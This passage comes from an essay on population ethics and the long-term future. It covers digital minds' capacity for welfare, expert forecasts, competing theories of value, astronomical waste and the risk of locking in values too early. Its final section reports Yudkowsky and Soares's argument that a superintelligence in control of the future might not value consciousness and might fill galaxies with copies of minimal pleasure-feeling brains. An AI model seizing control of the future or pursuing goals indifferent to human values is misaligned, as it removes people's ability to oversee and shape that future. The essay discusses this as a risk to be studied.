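The answers may also exaggerate the differences. Someone who knows only that one experience was clearly stronger may say "twice as strong" because that is the first round number that comes to mind.

The survey therefore modestly supports the idea that a few experiences are far better than the rest, but it doesn't show that they can be millions of times better. It also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because all the participants had human brains. But if intensity really varies a hundredfold within one brain, what a mind is doing could matter much more than how big it is.

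### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad also asked their 67 experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how much of all digital welfare would belong, ten years later, to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The group included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 in AI research or policy, 7 forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

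The most common answer was 0%. The median was 7.5% and the mean 23.1%, so a minority expected such minds to be very important. Sceptics thought such minds would be hard to build so soon and that companies would have little reason to try. Some also expected that extra computing power would allow finer distinctions and cleverer behaviour without proportionally increasing the capacity for joy or suffering. Others replied that this capacity has no clear upper limit, and that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects.

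The experts expected much faster growth from large populations. They estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans:

| Number of humans matched | Median estimate in years | Mean in years, excluding "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

These are forecasts of what people will build, which may have little to do with what would do the most good. The survey also excluded minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, so it doesn't cover vast numbers of insect-like minds. A capacity for welfare includes a capacity for suffering, and one in five of those who answered expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall.

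### When adding up welfare isn't enough

Not everyone thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that theories of population ethics can disagree sharply about whether to create many modest lives or a few excellent ones. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and subtracts value if its welfare is below that level.

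Suppose v(s) is the square root of s, there are 40,000 units of resources, and the critical level is 10. Minds of size 1 would have a total welfare of 40,000, but each would be 9 below the critical level, so together they would count as −360,000. The best size is now 400, which gives a hundred minds that each have a welfare of 20 and together count as 1,000. People who cared only about *average* welfare would give all 40,000 units to a single mind with a welfare of 200.

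Giving priority to those who are worse off can favor many small minds instead. Suppose we add up the square root of each life's value, so that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. With a = 1.2, splitting one mind into 100 then raises the total about sixfold, whereas without the square roots it cut the total to 40%. One large mind would be better only if a were above 2. But philosophers disagree about whether this priority applies to minds that don't exist yet.

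Equality by itself doesn't favour either large or small minds, because neither a trillion identical small minds nor a single giant mind would involve any inequality. Inequality becomes a problem when giant and small minds live together, especially if the giants need most of the resources.

Relationships are harder to fit into the formula because they involve more than one mind. A hundred minds could form 4,950 pairs of friends, while a single large mind would have no friends. If friendship is good in itself, the value of a population isn't just the number of minds multiplied by v(s). But larger minds might be better friends. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship may consist of things like loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and that digital minds could have more and closer friends than we can, and keep them for far longer.

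It also matters whether a mind already exists. Some philosophers think we have reason to make existing people happier, but no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. On this view, enlarging an existing mind does some good, while using the same resources to create a hundred new minds benefits nobody who would have existed anyway. It could therefore be right to let a mind keep growing even with a = 0.5, when the new minds would have ten times as much welfare in total. But a strict version of this view implausibly implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

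## What the answers imply for the long-term future

A civilisation that spread through space would face these choices on an enormous scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it would probably lose most of the possible value if nobody made a serious effort to find out what was best and bring it about, even if everyone in it was rich, free and happy.

### Measuring a future against extinction

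To compare futures, they give early human extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" a value of 1. A best feasible future is one so good that only about one possible future in 10,000 would be better. They value any other future by comparing it with a gamble between these two. For example, a future has a value of 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of early extinction. A future above 0.5 is "mostly great", and one above 0.9 is a eutopia.

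A future can achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value without anyone in it having a bad life. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with 1/100,000 of that value may sound hollow, though our own world might score very low even without its harm and pain.

Their main test case is "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion very happy people live on Earth or beyond it and do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, science keeps advancing, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. A moral view is "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best one, and "fussy" if very few do.

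### Linear views and the ceiling on experience

On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only one of the 20 billion or so galaxies within reach would achieve one 20-billionth of the best outcome, because value grows in proportion to resources. Common-sense utopia would do far worse, because it uses only one of about 10^22 reachable stars. Even if it used that star perfectly, it would score 10^-22, so a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better. (Moorhouse and MacAskill add that someone could accept this and still think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.)

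A civilisation would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and what counts as nearly the best depends on how good experiences can get. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said much the same about a few seconds of bliss during his epileptic attacks. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. But the two had very similar brains, and nobody knows how much better the experiences of more complex and powerful minds could be. If the best minds got 1,000 times as much value from each unit of resources as happy humans do, a universe full of happy humans would score only 0.001 on a scale where a universe full of the best minds scores 1.

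Moorhouse and MacAskill think that being unsure about this is enough to make a linear view fussy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best minds are 1,000 times as good as humans in this sense, and a 90% chance that they are no better. On average, the best use of resources is then about 101 times as good as filling the universe with happy humans, which achieves only about 1% of the *expected* best value. But there is a 90% chance that filling the universe with happy humans achieves everything possible, so the target looks narrow if we compare the averages but not if we ask what will probably happen.

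### Why bounded views can also be fussy

If value has a ceiling, a civilisation might get close to it with modest resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so if there were already a million civilisations as good as our best feasible one, achieving half our potential would add almost exactly half as much value as achieving all of it.

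A ceiling on the *difference* humanity makes would be easier to approach, but the result depends on how the view combines good things with bad ones. Suppose x units of good add x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, and x units of bad subtract the same amount. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another has 5 of good and none of bad. If we apply the formula to good and bad separately, the first scores 0.41 and the second 0.83. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying it, the first scores 0.9, which is higher than the second's 0.83.

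Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural, but it makes large civilisations very hard to get right. If common-sense utopia contains one unit of good, it scores 0.5 out of a possible 1. In a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars, a single star's worth of bad things would subtract 0.5, leaving at most half the possible value.

A civilisation could avoid this problem by staying small. If one part in a million of what it creates is bad, it scores about 0.998 with 1,000 stars, 0.5 with a million and almost 0 with 10^22. The view is therefore fussy about civilisations that fill the universe, but not about ones that stay small. Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that civilisations that survive will probably expand.

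Subtracting the bad from the good first produces an easygoing view, which they consider implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled several million galaxies of joy, the future would be no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, even a small risk of a terrible future could make extinction look preferable.

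They say little about views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because they think these views share the problems of the other two kinds. On such a view, a future can be far smaller than the largest possible one and still achieve most of the value. If value were the base-ten logarithm of the number of happy people, common-sense utopia would be worth 11, and the same society around every reachable star would be worth 33. Filling one average galaxy this way would achieve 69% of that maximum.

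### What the scores assume

The scores require a complete ranking, in which any two futures are either equally good or one is better. *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that contains the essay, calls this "a very substantive assumption" in a note, and it may well fail for the futures that matter here. Someone who compares a civilisation of composers with a civilisation of mathematicians may think that neither is better, and still think so if the composers were slightly happier. If there are many very different futures that no other future is better than, the target is wider than the scores suggest.

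The scores also count caution as a judgement about value. By this definition, anyone who prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction must think the utopia has at least half the value of the best future. But they might think the best future is a thousand times better than the utopia and still refuse to risk extinction for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that obey the standard axioms of decision theory, which rule out that attitude.

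Another of their arguments treats value as the product of independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand exceeds 0.48. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. But the number of factors depends partly on how finely you divide them. Splitting happiness into joy and contentment, for example, would halve the average without changing the futures themselves.

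Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to any attempt to calculate the best future. It draws on John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" to argue that people discover what is worth wanting by living and by arguing with one another. This is a good reason to distrust precise scores for experiences nobody has had, but a weaker one to give up comparing futures, and the article accepts that some are much better than others.

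### The case for a ceiling near common-sense utopia

The opposing case starts from the appeal of common-sense utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reports its authors' intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the Moorhouse and MacAskill essay, reports that intuition still strongly favours the guaranteed utopia when the gamble offers a 10% chance of the best future.

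These intuitions support a weaker conclusion than they seem to. Refusing the 0.1% chance implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001, and refusing the 10% chance implies only that it is worth more than 0.1. To conclude that it is mostly great, you would have to refuse a 50% chance too. Still, even a value of 0.1 is incompatible with a linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth at most 10^-22.

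A ceiling on how good outcomes can be also avoids some paradoxes. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The average prize is infinite, so someone who valued prizes in proportion to their size should pay any price to play. If no outcome could be more than twice as good as common-sense utopia, and losing meant extinction, it would never be worth giving up that utopia for a gamble with less than a 50% chance of winning.

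Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously the intuition that nothing could be much better than common-sense utopia, but they think it is mistaken. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then see plenty of room for improvement once they have it. People in common-sense utopia might feel the same. We have also only ever had human experiences, so we are poorly placed to judge how much better things could be.

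Someone who can't decide between the views could average their scores. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, for an average of about 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. If it is far larger on the unbounded view, the average ends up close to that view's score.

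### A ceiling set by variety

The range of possible experiences sets a different kind of ceiling. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents a draft theory that MacAskill has been developing with Christian Tarsney. It treats kinds of experience as points on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value in a small region around its point, and near-duplicates add less and less. The value of a world with no suffering is the total across the map.

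In a simplified version, the map is a grid of nine squares, and most experiences light up neighboring squares as well as their own. A varied population can approach a value of 9, but copies of one experience can never be worth more than 6, however many there are. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of squares, so repeating a single experience would achieve a tiny share of the possible value.

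On this theory, endless new experiences would not bring endless value. The draft keeps the total finite by assuming either that the map is finite or that the value of its further regions shrinks fast enough. One reader of the newsletter version of Forethought's *The Saturation View* asked why value should have a ceiling instead of growing logarithmically. Part of the draft's answer is that a ceiling avoids conclusions MacAskill finds unacceptable, but that won't persuade anyone willing to accept those conclusions.

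Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety, and *The Reified Referent* adds that a pattern nobody experiences can't be valuable in itself. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says most people would choose a long life of varied joys over endless repeats of their best moment, even if they could never get bored. The comparison only partly supports his view, because a person with a varied life enjoys all of it, while nobody lives all the lives in a varied universe.

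Suffering is a bigger problem for MacAskill's theory. If near-duplicates of misery also count for less and less, adding a vast amount of suffering to an already terrible world could be almost harmless. MacAskill considers the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

### Three futures compared

The table shows how each of the four main views would most naturally rank three futures: a common-sense utopia confined to a single star, a galaxy of hedonium, and a galaxy of very different minds that keep growing. An average galaxy has about 500 billion stars, so the last two futures have about 500 billion times the resources of the first.

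| View | Likely order, best first | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing minds never run out of new things to experience | Growing minds, common-sense utopia, hedonium | Giving repeated bliss even a little value could move hedonium up |
| The largest gains lie in new kinds of feeling | Growing minds, hedonium, common-sense utopia | Hedonium could win if only pleasantness counts |
| Worthwhile novelty runs out | Growing minds, common-sense utopia, hedonium | The top two could almost tie if numbers matter little |
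| A good life doesn't need endless novelty | For hedonists: hedonium, growing minds, common-sense utopia | People who value friendship or achievement would probably put hedonium last |

The second row also depends on the minds having experiences. If Pearce is right about computers, a galaxy of software would contain no unified experience, and common-sense utopia would rank first.

Much of the disagreement is about size rather than novelty. If value grows in proportion to resources, common-sense utopia beats the galaxy of hedonium only if a star's worth of hedonium has less than a 500-billionth of the value of a star's worth of happy people. Anyone who ranks hedonium last must therefore think either that hedonium is worth practically nothing or that value grows much more slowly than resources. If value instead follows x/(1 + x), it always stays below 1, so if common-sense utopia again scores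 0.5, neither galaxy could be more than twice as good.

Size also explains why growing minds come first in the third row. If novelty runs out, each may have a life only slightly better than a human's, but the galaxy can hold vastly more of them.

### What delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He put the number of stars in our local supercluster of galaxies at about 10^13. If each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and simulating a person took 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support 10^38 people at a time. If each person lived for a century, one second of delay would mean about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

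Bostrom concludes that people who want the greatest total well-being should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of 10 million years would waste only 1% of a billion-year future. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of losing everything by one percentage point.

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want faster progress, because most of them will otherwise die before they can benefit. How much more depends on what a person would gain from becoming a far larger mind. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 1, and faster progress would give someone a 1% chance of a million times the resources. That chance is worth 10,000 ordinary lives if value rises in proportion to resources, but only 0.07 of one if each tenfold increase in resources adds 1, since the larger life would then be worth 7. Bostrom thought it far from clear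 that the gains from greater mental powers must decline sharply.

### Keeping only human minds

A civilisation that allowed only human minds might lose far more than one that waited. If minds that kept growing got ten times as much value from the same resources, a linear view of value implies that the human-only civilisation would lose 90% of its potential. But the loss could be small if worthwhile new experiences run out just above the human level of intelligence.

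On the Saturation View, the loss could be huge even if human lives were as good as any others. MacAskill says that a future of joyful, highly varied lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of those lives were of human origin or inspiration. If Pearce's guess of a million very different kinds of experience is right, and each kind is worth the same, a civilisation limited to ten of them would achieve 0.001% of the possible value.

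But nobody has a neutral way to measure regions of this map. MacAskill says he chose its mathematical structure to give the results he wants, so someone who thought human love mattered most could draw a map on which it filled most of the space. A civilisation also may not have to choose between keeping room for humans and pursuing the best outcome. On a linear view, reserving a whole galaxy for humans would give up at most one 20-billionth of the value of that outcome.

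### Fixing values too early

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to lock in its values permanently might do so before it had thought about them properly. Thinking may not be enough to judge new kinds of experience, since people may need to have an experience to know what it is worth, and having it may change what they want. People who locked in the future's values now would be judging a huge range of possible experiences they had never had.

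Waiting seems like a small loss by comparison. A thousand years of exploration would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. If waiting added a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year, that risk would also reduce the future's expected value by about 0.1%, a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. Even then, waiting would be worthwhile if it gave a 1% chance of doubling the value of the future.

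*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests practical ways to keep such choices open, including temporarily banning claims on resources in space and making laws on digital minds expire unless governments renew them. It also gives the hypothetical example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Despite being safer, this choice would be worse, because it would lower the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the loss.

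Exploration might not lead to agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares people who reflect on their values to walkers. Two walkers who start together will still be close after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. People who redesigned their own minds along the way might end up even further apart. In the same essay, MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5% to 10% of its potential.

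### Whether a superintelligence would want new experiences

These comparisons concern what a civilisation could choose, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Losing the Future* that a superintelligence in control of the future might not want any such experiences. The chess computer Deep Blue played well without pleasure or pain, and their best guess is that a superintelligence could get everything it wanted without being conscious. An AI that wasn't conscious would probably have no reason to become conscious, and a conscious AI might remove its own consciousness if it neither needed nor valued it.

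They think a feature of minds will survive into the distant future mainly if something wants it there. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about *happy* experiences lower still. So an endless range of wonderful experiences could be possible without anyone ever having them.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are guessing, because nobody knows whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. If it is, a superintelligence might have experiences without having wanted them. But the two doubt that most superintelligences would feel boredom, so such a superintelligence would still have little reason to look for new experiences. It might explore only while exploring was useful, like Yudkowsky's paperclip maker.

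Even an AI that valued happiness might fill the galaxies with a kind of hedonium, made of endless copies of the smallest brain able to feel pleasure. They think this would probably be an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the more varied future it replaced.
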